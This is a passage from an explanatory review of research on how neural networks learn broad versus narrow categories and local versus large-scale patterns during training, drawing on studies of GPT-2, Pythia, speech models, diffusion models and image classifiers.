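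The bigger difficulty for the theory is that the strongest modes of natural text need not be categories like "animal". Zhao and Thrampoulidis computed the modes for simplified versions of two text collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and found that most single modes had no clear meaning. Recognisable groups appeared only when they combined the five to seven strongest modes and collected the words with the same pattern of positive and negative scores. Most of these groups were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names, but a few were not, such as months. Adding modes one at a time did narrow the groups from broad mixtures to particular verb forms. In natural text, learning coarse distinctions first may therefore mean learning to distinguish verbs from names well before plants from animals.

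### Verbs in GPT-2

Work on real training runs also began with grammar. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that a recurrent language model (an older design) learned parts of speech earlier than topics. This only loosely fits a broad-first account, because topics describe whole passages and aren't subdivisions of parts of speech.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether GPT-2 small first learns what a class of verbs has in common or what is specific to each verb. Linguists disagree about the same question in children. Some think children form abstract categories early and use them to learn new verbs, while others think they first memorise how people use individual verbs and generalise later.

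Jian and Manning used four classes of verbs. After verbs like "give" and "sell", the words "to the" usually introduce a recipient, and after verbs like "go" and "flee" they introduce a place. The other two classes take "with": one contains verbs like "speak" and "meet", the other verbs like "spray" and "load". For each verb they collected real sentences, cut them off after "to the" or "with the", and averaged the model's predictions for the next word. They then compared verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of these averages:

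D(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖C) + ½ KL(B‖C), with C = ½(A + B)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. D is zero when the model predicts the same words after both verbs and highest when the predictions have no words in common. Unlike accuracy, D doesn't require deciding in advance which words are correct. It also starts near zero in an untrained model, so the first increase marks the start of learning.

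They followed these divergences over 450 checkpoints and 400,000 training steps. For the verbs that take "to", the two classes became distinguishable 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For the verbs that take "with", both differences began to appear together. By step 300 the recipient verbs and the place verbs formed two clear blocks. The gap between them was widest at step 3,000, but verbs in the same class continued to diverge until the end of training. Three runs with different random starting weights gave the same pattern.

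The 50-step lead is the weakest part of this evidence. Jian and Manning identified the class difference with a significance test over many pairs of verbs, which can detect a tiny but consistent effect. They dated the differences between individual verbs by the rise of an average, which is probably less sensitive. The finding that verbs within a class never diverged before the classes did is more robust. A learner that memorised verbs one by one should show the opposite order.

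They confirmed this with a simple memoriser that counts the words found with each verb. As it processed more text, the recipient verbs first moved apart and later came back together, and the two classes separated only after that. This comparison rules out the idea that word counts alone force the class-first order. But the memoriser is a little unfair as a model of learning, because with few examples any two verbs will have different counts by chance, and it can't use what it learns about "give" to predict what follows "sell". GPT-2 can, because the two verbs share most of its weights.

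A second experiment gives a less clear answer. In "the person that they sold the land to", the recipient comes at the start, so no noun should follow "to". In its broadest form, this rule covers all verbs, but GPT-2 didn't learn it for all of them at once. The median onset was step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". The model generalised across each class immediately but learned the rule separately for the two classes, so it started at a level between the single verb and all verbs. Jian and Manning note that differences in frequency could explain why one class came before the other.

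### Thirty-five categories in a few checkpoints

Among the studies of natural text, the one with the most word categories shows the least sign that models learn broad categories before narrow ones. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the last set of weights in the Pythia models, called the readout or unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. To score a word as a possible next word, the model multiplies that word's row by its final hidden activity. If the rows for animal words point in a similar direction, a single change in the activity can make all the animal words more likely.

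He and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, on two thirds of the words and tested it on the rest. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% at the end of training. They counted a category as readable once its probe's accuracy stayed at 55% or more, and at least five points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories met this standard by step 1,000 of 143,000, and for 33 of them accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency, word length and similar properties could not explain the result.

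This result doesn't show whether the model learns a broad category before its parts, although it looks like evidence that the model learns its categories all at once. The 35 categories form a flat list that includes animals but not birds or fish. The linear theory predicts that categories of similar breadth will differ somewhat in timing, because some patterns are stronger than others. The larger Pythia-1B shows such a spread, with the first category becoming readable at step 128, the median one at step 512 and the last at step 2,000.

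The checkpoints are also too far apart to reveal a modest delay. Between steps 128 and 1,000, Pythia has public checkpoints only at 256 and 512, so the step count roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Based on Nava and Wyart's curve, the bird–fish split should take about 1.4 times as long as the plant–animal split. If the onsets fell at random relative to the checkpoints, both would occur between the same two checkpoints about half the time.

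The learning rate makes this worse, because Pythia's warm-up lasts until step 1,430 and most of these categories emerge while the rate is still rising. If it rises in a straight line from zero, the total amount of learning grows with the square of the number of steps. A 1.4-fold delay in the theory then becomes a delay of only about 1.2-fold in training steps, which would not show up in the checkpoints about three times in four.

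The low threshold compresses the timeline further, since a probe can reach 55% with only a weak trace of a category. I therefore think the Pythia result rules out delays as large as those in the artificial grammar, where each level took two or three times as long as the one before, at least among categories this broad. It is still compatible with the smaller delays that word co-occurrence predicts. A better test would use nested categories and checkpoints as close together as Jian and Manning's for GPT-2.

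The readout (the output weights) can also lag behind the rest of the model. He and colleagues tested whether models could choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final hidden activity could identify almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choices were still at chance. In small models trained for the purpose, He and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the readout. At four times the normal rate, its features typically peaked at step 32 instead of step 64, and at a quarter of the normal rate they peaked at step 128. The final error hardly changed.

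So part of the timing of the 35 categories may come from a training setting that has little to do with the categories themselves. The same caution applies to Jian and Manning's results, because they compared predictions, which pass through the readout. GPT-2's hidden activity might distinguish "give" from "sell" while its output weights can still express only what the two verbs share.

### When training acts on a category

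A probe shows that a category has become readable, but not when training was working on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the latter in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They calculated how the prediction error would change if each number in the model's hidden activity changed slightly, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the error most. They then measured how much of this sensitivity lies along the directions that a probe uses to read a particular concept.

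Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the probe uses ten. Ten random directions would capture 1% of the squared sensitivity on average. If the probe's directions capture 4%, four times as much, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. The team then subtracted the score of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels for the same words, because a probe can succeed by memorising words. They called the difference Concept Energy.

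In a two-layer linear network, the training signal that reaches the hidden layer along a mode has size √a × (s − a), where a is the mode's current strength and s is its final strength. This signal peaks when a is a third of s, and the mode grows fastest a little later, when a is half of s. If concepts in language models behaved like these modes, the training signal for each concept would peak once, shortly before the concept became much easier to read.

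The first half of this prediction held for most concepts. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech, noun categories and word frequencies, over 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest improvement in the probe for 11 concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. But the result depends on using the first peak. The counts drop to eight and seven with the highest peak, and to four in each model with the step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated.

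Parts of speech and noun categories come closest in this set to a broad distinction and a finer one within it, since every animal word in the noun categories is also a noun. Concept Energy for the grammatical and semantic concepts mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, the same period in which the 35 categories became readable. The gaps between checkpoints again roughly doubled each time, so a short delay between the two levels would be hard to detect.

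The single-peak pattern was less consistent. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak, and training pressure on some concepts rose again long after probes could read them. For example, Pythia's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 or 256 and then moved away, but the frequencies remained easy to read from its activity, and their Concept Energy rose again later. This may happen when an old distinction becomes useful for something new. But Concept Energy is a share of the total, so it can also rise when pressure on other concepts falls. It also measures only how sensitive the error is to certain directions, so a high value doesn't prove that the model relies on the concept to make its predictions.

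## Why do networks also learn local patterns before large-scale ones?

Networks learn local patterns first mainly because neighbouring parts of a text, recording or picture predict each other more strongly than distant parts do. They can still learn broad categories before narrow ones, because the breadth of a category is separate from the size of a pattern. In some studies of language models, however, detectors for single words appeared early in training and detectors for whole groups of words appeared later, which is harder to reconcile with learning broad categories first.

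### From word counts to word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n words. An n-gram model predicts the last word of a run by counting how often each word followed the earlier ones in some collection of text. When n is 1, the prediction doesn't depend on context, so the model just guesses common words. When n is 2, the prediction depends on one earlier word, and when n is 5, it depends on four.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared these simple predictions with those of 1,418 language-model checkpoints. They used about 78,000 words in sentences that did not appear in any model's training data. Early in training, the models' probabilities correlated best with word frequency. The correlation with predictions based on two-word sequences peaked next, followed by those based on longer sequences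 in turn. After each peak the correlation fell, and it fell further in larger models.

The sequence doesn't depend on the transformer design. Michaelov and colleagues also trained Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without a transformer's attention layers. When these models and a set of transformers were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from training step 80 onwards.

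In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues measured how much of early training this accounts for. The predictions of two Pythia models very quickly came to match the true frequencies of single words and word pairs. Over the same period, the training error came close to the lowest value a model could reach with those frequencies alone.

Distance isn't the only factor, however. Michaelov and colleagues also measured how similar each word's meaning was to the average meaning of all the earlier words in its sentence. This similarity correlated with the models' predictions after just 10 to 100 training steps. One version of the measure mostly tracked word frequency. Another, based on Wikipedia, was much less tied to frequency, and its correlation with the predictions peaked at about the same time as that of three-word sequences. The models may therefore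 pick up the general subject of a sentence while they still track the order of only a few words. Part of the correlation could arise because the words in a common three-word sequence tend to be related in meaning.

### Sounds, words and syntax

Networks that learn from speech have to start with smaller units, because a recording doesn't mark where one sound or word ends and the next begins. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) followed a speech model called Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns by filling in hidden stretches of audio. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activity along which the distances between items matched distances from linguistics. The distance between two vowels was the number of differences in how the mouth forms them, and the distance between two nouns was the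 number of steps between them in WordNet. For syntax, the distance between two words in a sentence was the number of grammatical links between them.

The match for vowels emerged first, then a partial match for noun meanings, then syntax. Each stage took roughly ten times as much input as the one before. The evidence for the middle stage is weak, because the model's final score for noun meanings was only 0.10, and a model of the same size trained on environmental sounds scored 0.065. That model probably scored so close because related nouns such as "dog" and "hunting dog" sound alike. Orhan and colleagues accept that the order of word meaning and syntax is unresolved. They also couldn't test for the full sequence in text models, whose input is already split into words and pieces of words.

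De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and measured nine kinds of structure every 1,000 steps. In four of the models, the match with basic acoustic features levelled off first, within about 10,000 steps. Individual sounds, syllables and words came next as a group, and parts of speech and syntax came last. One Wav2Vec 2.0 model overtook a model trained on non-speech sounds on most linguistic measures at around step 10,000, but took until about step 25,000 to do so on parts of speech and about step 50,000 on syntax.

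The order of learning followed the length of the patterns more closely than how abstract they were. Word meaning is more abstract than word form, but the measures of meaning sometimes levelled off before the measure of form. De Heer Kloots and colleagues warn that their measures of meaning may partly reflect pronunciation. Parts of speech emerged after the forms of individual words, even though they are among the broadest categories of words and breadth alone would predict the reverse. This is probably because whether a word is a noun or a verb often depends on the words around it, so the model has to combine information from more than one word.

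The other two models show that the order also depends on the training task. HuBERT learns to predict which cluster a hidden stretch of audio belongs to. The first round of training uses clusters of simple acoustic features. The second trains a new network on clusters taken from a middle layer of the first network, which already reflect some linguistic structure. The different kinds of structure developed much more in parallel in the second round. Both rounds used the same data and architecture, so the order can't come only from the structure of speech.

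A network can learn skills in a consistent order and still improve at all of them from the start. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models and tested them on 96 language tasks throughout training. The models tended to learn the tasks in the same order, but they improved from the first steps even on the tasks they learned last. The linear theory predicts something similar, since all modes start growing at the same time but at different rates.

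### Why larger parts need more examples

A theory of why local patterns come first needs data in which small parts form larger ones, as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an artificial grammar that produces such data. Each sentence begins as a single hidden symbol, one of v possibilities. The grammar replaces this symbol with a string of s symbols from the level below, then does the same to each new symbol, reaching the visible tokens after L rounds. Each symbol has m possible replacement strings, and the grammar picks one at random. These strings are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No two symbols share a string, so each string identifies the symbol it replaced.

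Suppose each level has 16 symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of eight synonymous pairs. After three rounds of replacement, a sentence has eight tokens. About 33.6 million sentences are possible, but a learner can find the rules from far fewer by working upwards.

The learner begins by memorising which pairs of neighbouring tokens the grammar allows. There are 16 × 8 = 128 of these, so it needs on the order of 128 examples. Next it has to work out which pairs are synonyms, meaning that they stand for the same hidden symbol. It can't see the symbols, but two pairs that occur near the same tokens are probably synonyms. The learner can then replace every pair with its symbol, which leaves a sentence half as long, and repeat the process one level up.

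Each repetition is harder because the clues get weaker. A token and a more distant pair are related only through a symbol higher in the tree, and random choices among synonyms on the way down blur the relationship. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated the typical size of the correlation when that common symbol is at level ℓ:

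C = 1 / √(v³ m^(ℓ+2))

A correlation estimated from P examples also contains random error, of typical size 1/√(v² m P). The real correlation stands out from this error once P is larger than about

P = v m^(ℓ+1)

Each step up the tree therefore shrinks the correlation by a factor of √m and multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

| Level of the rule | Tokens covered | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
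| 1 | 2 | 128 |
| 2 | 4 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful. (The first row is smaller than the formula gives because memorising pairs doesn't require any comparison of their surroundings.)

Favero and colleagues tested this with diffusion models, which learn to undo random corruption of their training data and generate new data by cleaning up pure noise step by step. The team trained models on different numbers of sentences from the grammar, then checked which rules 1,024 generated sentences obeyed. With moderate amounts of data, the models followed the low-level rules but broke the higher ones. In grammars with two levels, the data needed to learn the top rules grew roughly as m³, as predicted. The amount of data needed by a simple algorithm that only groups strings by their correlations grew at the same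 rate. This supports the idea that the networks rely on the same correlations, although it doesn't show that they use them in the same way.

### Text and images from half-trained models

Diffusion models trained on natural text show a similar progression, even though natural text doesn't follow such simple rules. Favero and colleagues trained one on about 10 billion tokens of web text and sampled text from it at several points during training. After 100 million tokens, it produced little more than strings of unrelated words. After 1 billion, short phrases made sense but full sentences were incoherent. By 10 billion, the text stayed coherent over longer stretches.

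They confirmed this by measuring how strongly tokens at different distances depended on each other in the generated text. They detected no dependence at any distance until about 70 million training tokens. Dependence then appeared and extended over longer and longer distances as training continued. This measurement doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a few samples, though it shows only that distant words are related, not that the text makes sense.

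During training on small ImageNet pictures, a model first generated textures, then broad regions of colour and vague structures, then shapes resembling objects or their parts, and finally whole scenes. When compared at different layers of a trained image classifier, the generated pictures became similar to real ones first in the early layers, which respond to small local features, and later in the deeper ones. Deeper layers are also more abstract, so this comparison can't separate the size of a pattern from its complexity.

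### Following features with a crosscoder

Probes test for categories that a researcher has chosen in advance. A crosscoder instead finds a set of features from the activity of several checkpoints at once, and can show when each of them appears. It is a small network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f(x) = σ(Σ E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c

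Here a_c(x) is the model's activity at checkpoint c when it processes token x. The weights E_c turn the activity from all the checkpoints into one shared list of feature strengths, f(x), and σ sets the weak ones to zero. The weights D_c then convert this list into a reconstruction, â_c(x), of the activity at each checkpoint. Training the crosscoder reduces the difference between a_c and â_c while penalising using many features.

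Each feature has a separate direction in D_c for every checkpoint. If a feature for plural nouns plays no part in the model's activity at step 128, the penalty shrinks the length of its direction at that step almost to zero. The length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this measure against linear probes and found that longer directions were associated with lower probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

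Researchers trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Some features existed before training began and slowly faded. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000, after the models had largely learned the frequencies of words and word pairs. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

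More complex features also tended to peak later, but the tendency was modest. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with the time of the peak at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The scale mixes breadth with size, because a feature for one word scores 1, a feature for a class of words scores 2, and one for a phrase or sentence structure scores 3. The correlation therefore can't show whether breadth or size matters.

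Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, focused on features that help a model match verbs to their subjects, as in "the women are". They estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared this effect across three checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a detector for the word ending "-ans" had 53% of its total effect across the checkpoints at 1 billion training tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A detector for plural nouns that refer to people had almost no effect at the first checkpoint and 68% of its total at the second. A detector for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the last.

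The multilingual model BLOOM changed in a similar way. After 6 billion tokens, many of its important features, such as a detector for English main verbs, worked in only one language. Later checkpoints relied more on features that several languages shared. The shift was clearest for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared few features with the others even at the end, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets. The trend has exceptions. Detectors for "man" and "woman" in Pythia were important at the first and last checkpoints but much less so in between, and a detector for relative pronouns worked across several languages in BLOOM from the earliest checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

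### Do single-word detectors contradict broad-first learning?

The move from "woman" to "plural nouns for people" is from a narrow category to a broader one, so the difference between breadth and size can't explain these results. But an early detector for "woman" doesn't show that the model has learned how women differ from men. A transformer gives each token its own random vector before training starts, so any two tokens are already distinguishable. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M existed from the beginning, which fits the view that early layers mainly detect single tokens. Progressive differentiation is about what a network learns to predict from a difference, such as that birds fly and fish swim, so it can hold even if the network can tell words apart from the start.

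Broad categories were probably also present when the single-word detectors were strongest. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so it reached 1 billion tokens at roughly step 500. He and colleagues could already read about half of their 35 word categories from the same model's output weights by step 512. A crosscoder may first represent such a category as many separate word features with similar directions, and only later as a single feature.

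The results from BLOOM may even fit the linear theory. In multilingual text, the broadest distinction is between languages, since French words occur mostly with other French words. BLOOM eventually had a feature for "boss" that was common to five languages. Because such a category spans languages, the model has to learn it from weaker patterns, and the theory predicts that it will do so later.

Orhan and colleagues challenge the broad-first order more directly. They found that the size of a WordNet category did not predict how early it emerged. For example, the main groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, did not separate before narrower groups such as dogs and cats. However, these timing results appear to come from their speech model, which represented noun meanings only weakly. The results are good evidence that the broad-first order is not universal, but weak evidence about models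 that learn from text.

### Kinds, parts and a common rule

The theories behind the two orders both use trees, but the branches mean different things. In the tree of living things that Saxe and colleagues studied, a branch connects a kind to a narrower kind, such as animal to bird. In the random hierarchy model, a branch connects a whole to one of its parts, such as a sentence to a phrase. The model's grammar has randomly chosen rules, so the symbols within a level don't form families as birds and fish do. Saxe's items have no smaller parts. Neither theory makes a prediction about the other's kind of order, so they can't contradict each other.

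A single model can also show both orders. Jones and McClelland's small transformer first learned to use the nearest word, and then separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish.

A possible common rule is that networks learn simple and frequent patterns first. Broad categories produce strong patterns because many items share their properties, and local patterns are strong because neighbouring parts are closely related. Both theories predict that networks learn strong patterns first, but they measure the delay for weaker ones differently. The linear theory gives the time a network takes to fit the true averages when it trains on them directly, and halving a mode's strength roughly doubles that time. The random hierarchy model gives the number of examples needed to distinguish those averages from chance, and halving a correlation quadruples that number. A delay in training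 time therefore can't be converted directly into a number of extra examples.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. It fits most of the evidence here, but predicts little unless one decides in advance what counts as simple. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full table of token pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while dividing the vocabulary into animals and everything else takes only one yes-or-no answer per token, so the division is much simpler by size. But the table is about as simple as a prediction can be when measured by context, because it uses only one earlier token. Language models learn the frequencies of token pairs before most of their features form, which fits measuring simplicity by context, but choosing that measure because it gives the right order doesn't explain why the order occurs.

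The frequency principle is more precise. Here, "frequency" means how rapidly the correct output changes as the input changes, not how often a word occurs. If a network learns a curve made of a slow wave and a fast one, it usually fits the slow wave first. The same idea could explain why image classifiers learn superclasses first. If photographs of animals resemble one another, the correct answer to "animal or artefact?" rarely changes between similar pictures, while the correct breed of dog changes often.

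The principle explains much less about how networks learn words. Word vectors start out random, so the model has no smooth arrangement of words over which an answer could change slowly. It first has to learn which words are similar, which is the process we need to explain. For pictures, the principle describes the relation between inputs and outputs, not the picture itself, so it doesn't mean that large shapes come before fine detail. The diffusion model that generated textures before broad regions of colour is therefore not a counterexample.

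When a network learns a pattern depends on how many of its parts have to change together before the pattern helps with prediction, as well as on how simple and common the pattern is. For example, text often repeats itself, so a model can use a simple rule: if "Ada" was followed by "Lovelace" earlier in a passage, predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. The rule works for any pair of words, but Ge and colleagues found that features for it mostly appeared after those that respond to the preceding token. To apply the rule, a model has to find the earlier "Ada", identify what came next and carry that word forward, and these operations are of little use separately.

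## Do fine distinctions depend on the coarse ones learned earlier?

There is little evidence that fine distinctions depend on coarse ones in the way that multiplication depends on addition. A network may learn coarse distinctions first without needing them to learn fine ones, just as most children walk before they can read, but a child who never walks can still learn to read. The linear theory predicts the coarse-first order without such dependence. The main evidence for dependence in image classifiers comes from an experiment that may have damaged the fine distinctions directly. Early training affects later learning in other ways, but it can hinder as well as help.

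### Order without dependence

In the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues, the growth equation for each mode contains only that mode's own strength. If we hold the animal–plant mode at zero throughout training in the four-item example, the canary–salmon mode still reaches half strength at 2.30 units of time, as before. The finished network outputs 0.75 instead of 1 for the canary's ability to fly, and −0.25 instead of 0 for the salmon's. But the difference between the two is still 1, so the network has learned the fine distinction in full.

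Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, came close to running this experiment. Their linear network had two parallel pathways whose outputs were added together. They blocked learning in one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed the second mode from the other, so the network couldn't learn that mode during those epochs. The open pathway still learned the remaining modes. When the blocked pathway reopened, it learned only the second mode.

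This independence is special to linear networks. In a nonlinear network, the meaning of one feature can depend on another. Stripes suggest a tiger if the animal is a cat and a zebra if it has hooves, so a network might have to tell cats from hoofed animals before stripes are much use. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of deep-network training in which hierarchical features emerge as a single procedure is repeated. The random hierarchy model is a clear case of dependence, but in that model large patterns depend on small ones, rather than narrow categories on broad ones.

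The order in which a network learns distinctions can't show whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 separated classes of verbs no later than the verbs within a class, while a simple memoriser separated the verbs within a class first. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) shows that a memoriser reproduces GPT-2's order if it reacts weakly enough to each new observation. Such a memoriser stores only individual examples, so its knowledge of "give" can't depend on an earlier concept of recipient verbs. The paper also questions whether knowledge of a class is separate from knowledge of its verbs. Part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell" but not with "go", so a learner that knows enough about "give" already knows something about its class.

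### Corrupting the superclasses

A direct test would be to disrupt only the coarse distinctions and check whether the fine ones still form. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues attempted something like this in *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* (2026), a preprint that covers 55 training runs on two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). According to the Nature Portfolio *Machine Learning Checklist* that accompanies the preprint, the networks were ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and CCT, which combines convolution with a transformer.

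The team tracked which images activated each feature. Features useful for the task in general emerged first and dominated early training. Features that grouped images by superclass came next, and those that picked out single classes came last. Other studies found that networks in ordinary training learn superclasses before classes, and this result adds a stage before both.

When Stecher and colleagues selectively corrupted the boundaries between superclasses, the networks became worse at forming the later distinctions between classes. The researchers take this to suggest that fine-grained learning depends on coherent broad categories, which they call a scaffold.

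A class label also fixes the superclass, so changing class labels alone can't make the superclass wrong and leave the class right. Relabeling a bulldog as a teapot, for example, makes both wrong. The preprint's abstract doesn't specify how the team corrupted the boundaries, and the checklist refers only to "noise conditions". If the team used wrong class labels, the networks lost some of the information they needed for the fine distinctions.

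Suppose that in a fifth of the training examples in the four-item case, an item appears with the properties of a random item from the other side of the animal–plant split. The singular value of the animal–plant mode falls from 1.73 to 1.04. The singular value of the canary–salmon mode also falls, from 1 to 0.8, because a fifth of the canary examples now carry no information about canaries. The last row of the table shows what happens if a fifth of the examples instead have the properties of the other item on the same side, so that a canary appears as a salmon.

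| Training examples | Half-rise time, animal against plant | Half-rise time, canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.49 | 2.30 |
| A fifth swapped across the broad split | 2.23 | 2.73 |
| A fifth swapped within each side | 1.49 | 3.40 |

Corrupting the broad split delays the fine one by about a fifth even though the two modes are independent, so impaired class learning alone does not show dependence. A better test compares swaps within a superclass with the same number of swaps across superclasses. When the modes are independent, swaps within a superclass harm fine learning more, as the last row shows. The opposite pattern in a real network would be much stronger evidence that fine learning depends on the broad categories. Another option is to give the network separate superclass labels and scramble only those, leaving the class labels correct.

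### Teaching the broad categories first

The preprint also reports the reverse experiment, in which a curriculum that built the broad categories first reduced the cost of differentiation by a factor of 6.7. The curriculum also halved overfitting, the tendency to do better on training images than on new ones, and barely changed accuracy.

This is harder to reconcile with independent modes, where learning the animal–plant mode first would not speed up the canary–salmon mode. But the saving may come from the detectors for edges, textures and shapes that a network gains from almost any initial training on photographs, rather than from the broad categories. A curriculum that begins with random groups of classes would also provide these detectors, so it would be the natural control, as it was in Malashin and colleagues' work on accuracy. The checklist also mentions a sweep of seven curricula. If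 the 6.7-fold saving comes from the best of the seven, a typical curriculum would save less.

Even if the benefit is real, it shows only that broad categories make fine distinctions easier to learn, not that a network needs them. The networks trained in the ordinary way reached about the same accuracy without a separate stage for broad categories. They may have needed the broad categories they learned on their own, but the curriculum doesn't test that.

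Earlier work gives some reason to doubt that curricula help much. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) derives the learning curves of simple networks that must find a few informative features among many noisy ones. In these networks, a curriculum speeds up learning when examples arrive in a stream, but the advantage disappears when the network can store and replay them. Image classifiers usually do see each photograph many times. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues also note that curricula seem to bring little benefit in practical deep learning. Their work concerns the order of examples, though, so a curriculum that moves from broad labels to narrow ones could behave differently.

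### Early features in a finished model

In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), the same team looked for a scaffold in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble crosscoders but describe activity at one checkpoint at a time, and matched features across checkpoints by the tokens that activated them. In Pythia-160M they found 51 features that persisted through most of training, 37 of which were present by step 1,000.

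Replacing all 51 features with their average values raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats, a large increase for a model whose final error is about 2.9 nats. Replacing a similar number of features that had no narrower ones beneath them made no measurable difference. Replacing features that were equally broad but less persistent raised the error by 0.57 nats, although the uncertainty ranges for the 0.90 and 0.57 figures overlap. The difference between the more and less persistent features was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

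So some early features matter a great deal to the finished model, but they mostly don't represent broad categories of meaning. The team split the 51 features by how confidently a language model could label them. The 19 hardest to label, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, accounted for essentially the whole effect. Removing the other 32, which include features for word endings and sentence openings, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Links between the broad features and narrower ones nearly always joined features active in overlapping contexts, and rarely joined a category to its members.

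Removing a feature at the end of training also can't show whether the model needed it to learn other features. Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say their image study included no comparable removal test, although its abstract calls the scaffold "load-bearing".

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, taught pretrained image networks several sets of classes one after another, with some replay of the earlier sets. They identified the directions in which the representations changed most as the networks learned the second set, then penalised changes along those directions when the networks learned the last set. This slowed the learning of new classes more than penalising random directions did, even when the random penalties prevented about the same amount of change.

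The preferred directions came partly from each network's earlier training. When two copies of a network learned different second tasks and then received identical training, each copy's later changes favoured the directions set by its own second task. This is good evidence that later learning reuses something established earlier. However, each task consisted of classes at the same level, and the shared directions need not correspond to any broad category. The networks had also finished pretraining before the experiment began, so they could probably already make the broad distinctions.

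### Why fine labels can prepare a network better

Narrow labels can prepare a network for later tasks better than broad ones. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of the standard ImageNet collection, with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy. They then fine-tuned each network on the standard 1,000 classes. The narrowest labels gave the best final accuracy. With about 1,000 pretraining labels, the network did hardly better than one trained on standard ImageNet alone, although ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images.

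Their explanation distinguishes common features from rare ones. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs. Some features appear in almost every picture of a cat, while others appear only in pictures of one breed. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the common features are enough to classify nearly all the training pictures, so little error remains to drive further learning. The network also has fewer examples from which to learn each rare feature. If there are five equally common breeds of cat, a feature specific to one breed appears in only a fifth of the cat pictures.

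Breed labels change both conditions. The features that cats share can't separate a Persian from a Siamese, so the network has to find features that can. And in pictures labelled "Persian", the features specific to Persians appear as often as the features of cats in general.

Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer nonlinear network and artificial images made of patches. In an easy image, some patches contain the feature common to the superclass and others contain the feature of the subclass. A hard image lacks the common feature and has misleading patches that weakly resemble the other superclass. A network trained on easy images with fine labels can classify hard images by the subclass feature. A network trained with coarse labels does worse on them because it has learned only the common feature well. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization* gives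 the same explanation of why fine labels help.

Here fine knowledge helps with the coarse decision, since the network recognises an unusual cat as a cat by recognising its breed. The theory also treats the common and rare features as uncorrelated, so neither is a part of the other. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a network keeps classes more separate when they share an arbitrary label than when they share a natural one. Classes grouped arbitrarily have no common feature that would let the network ignore the differences between them.

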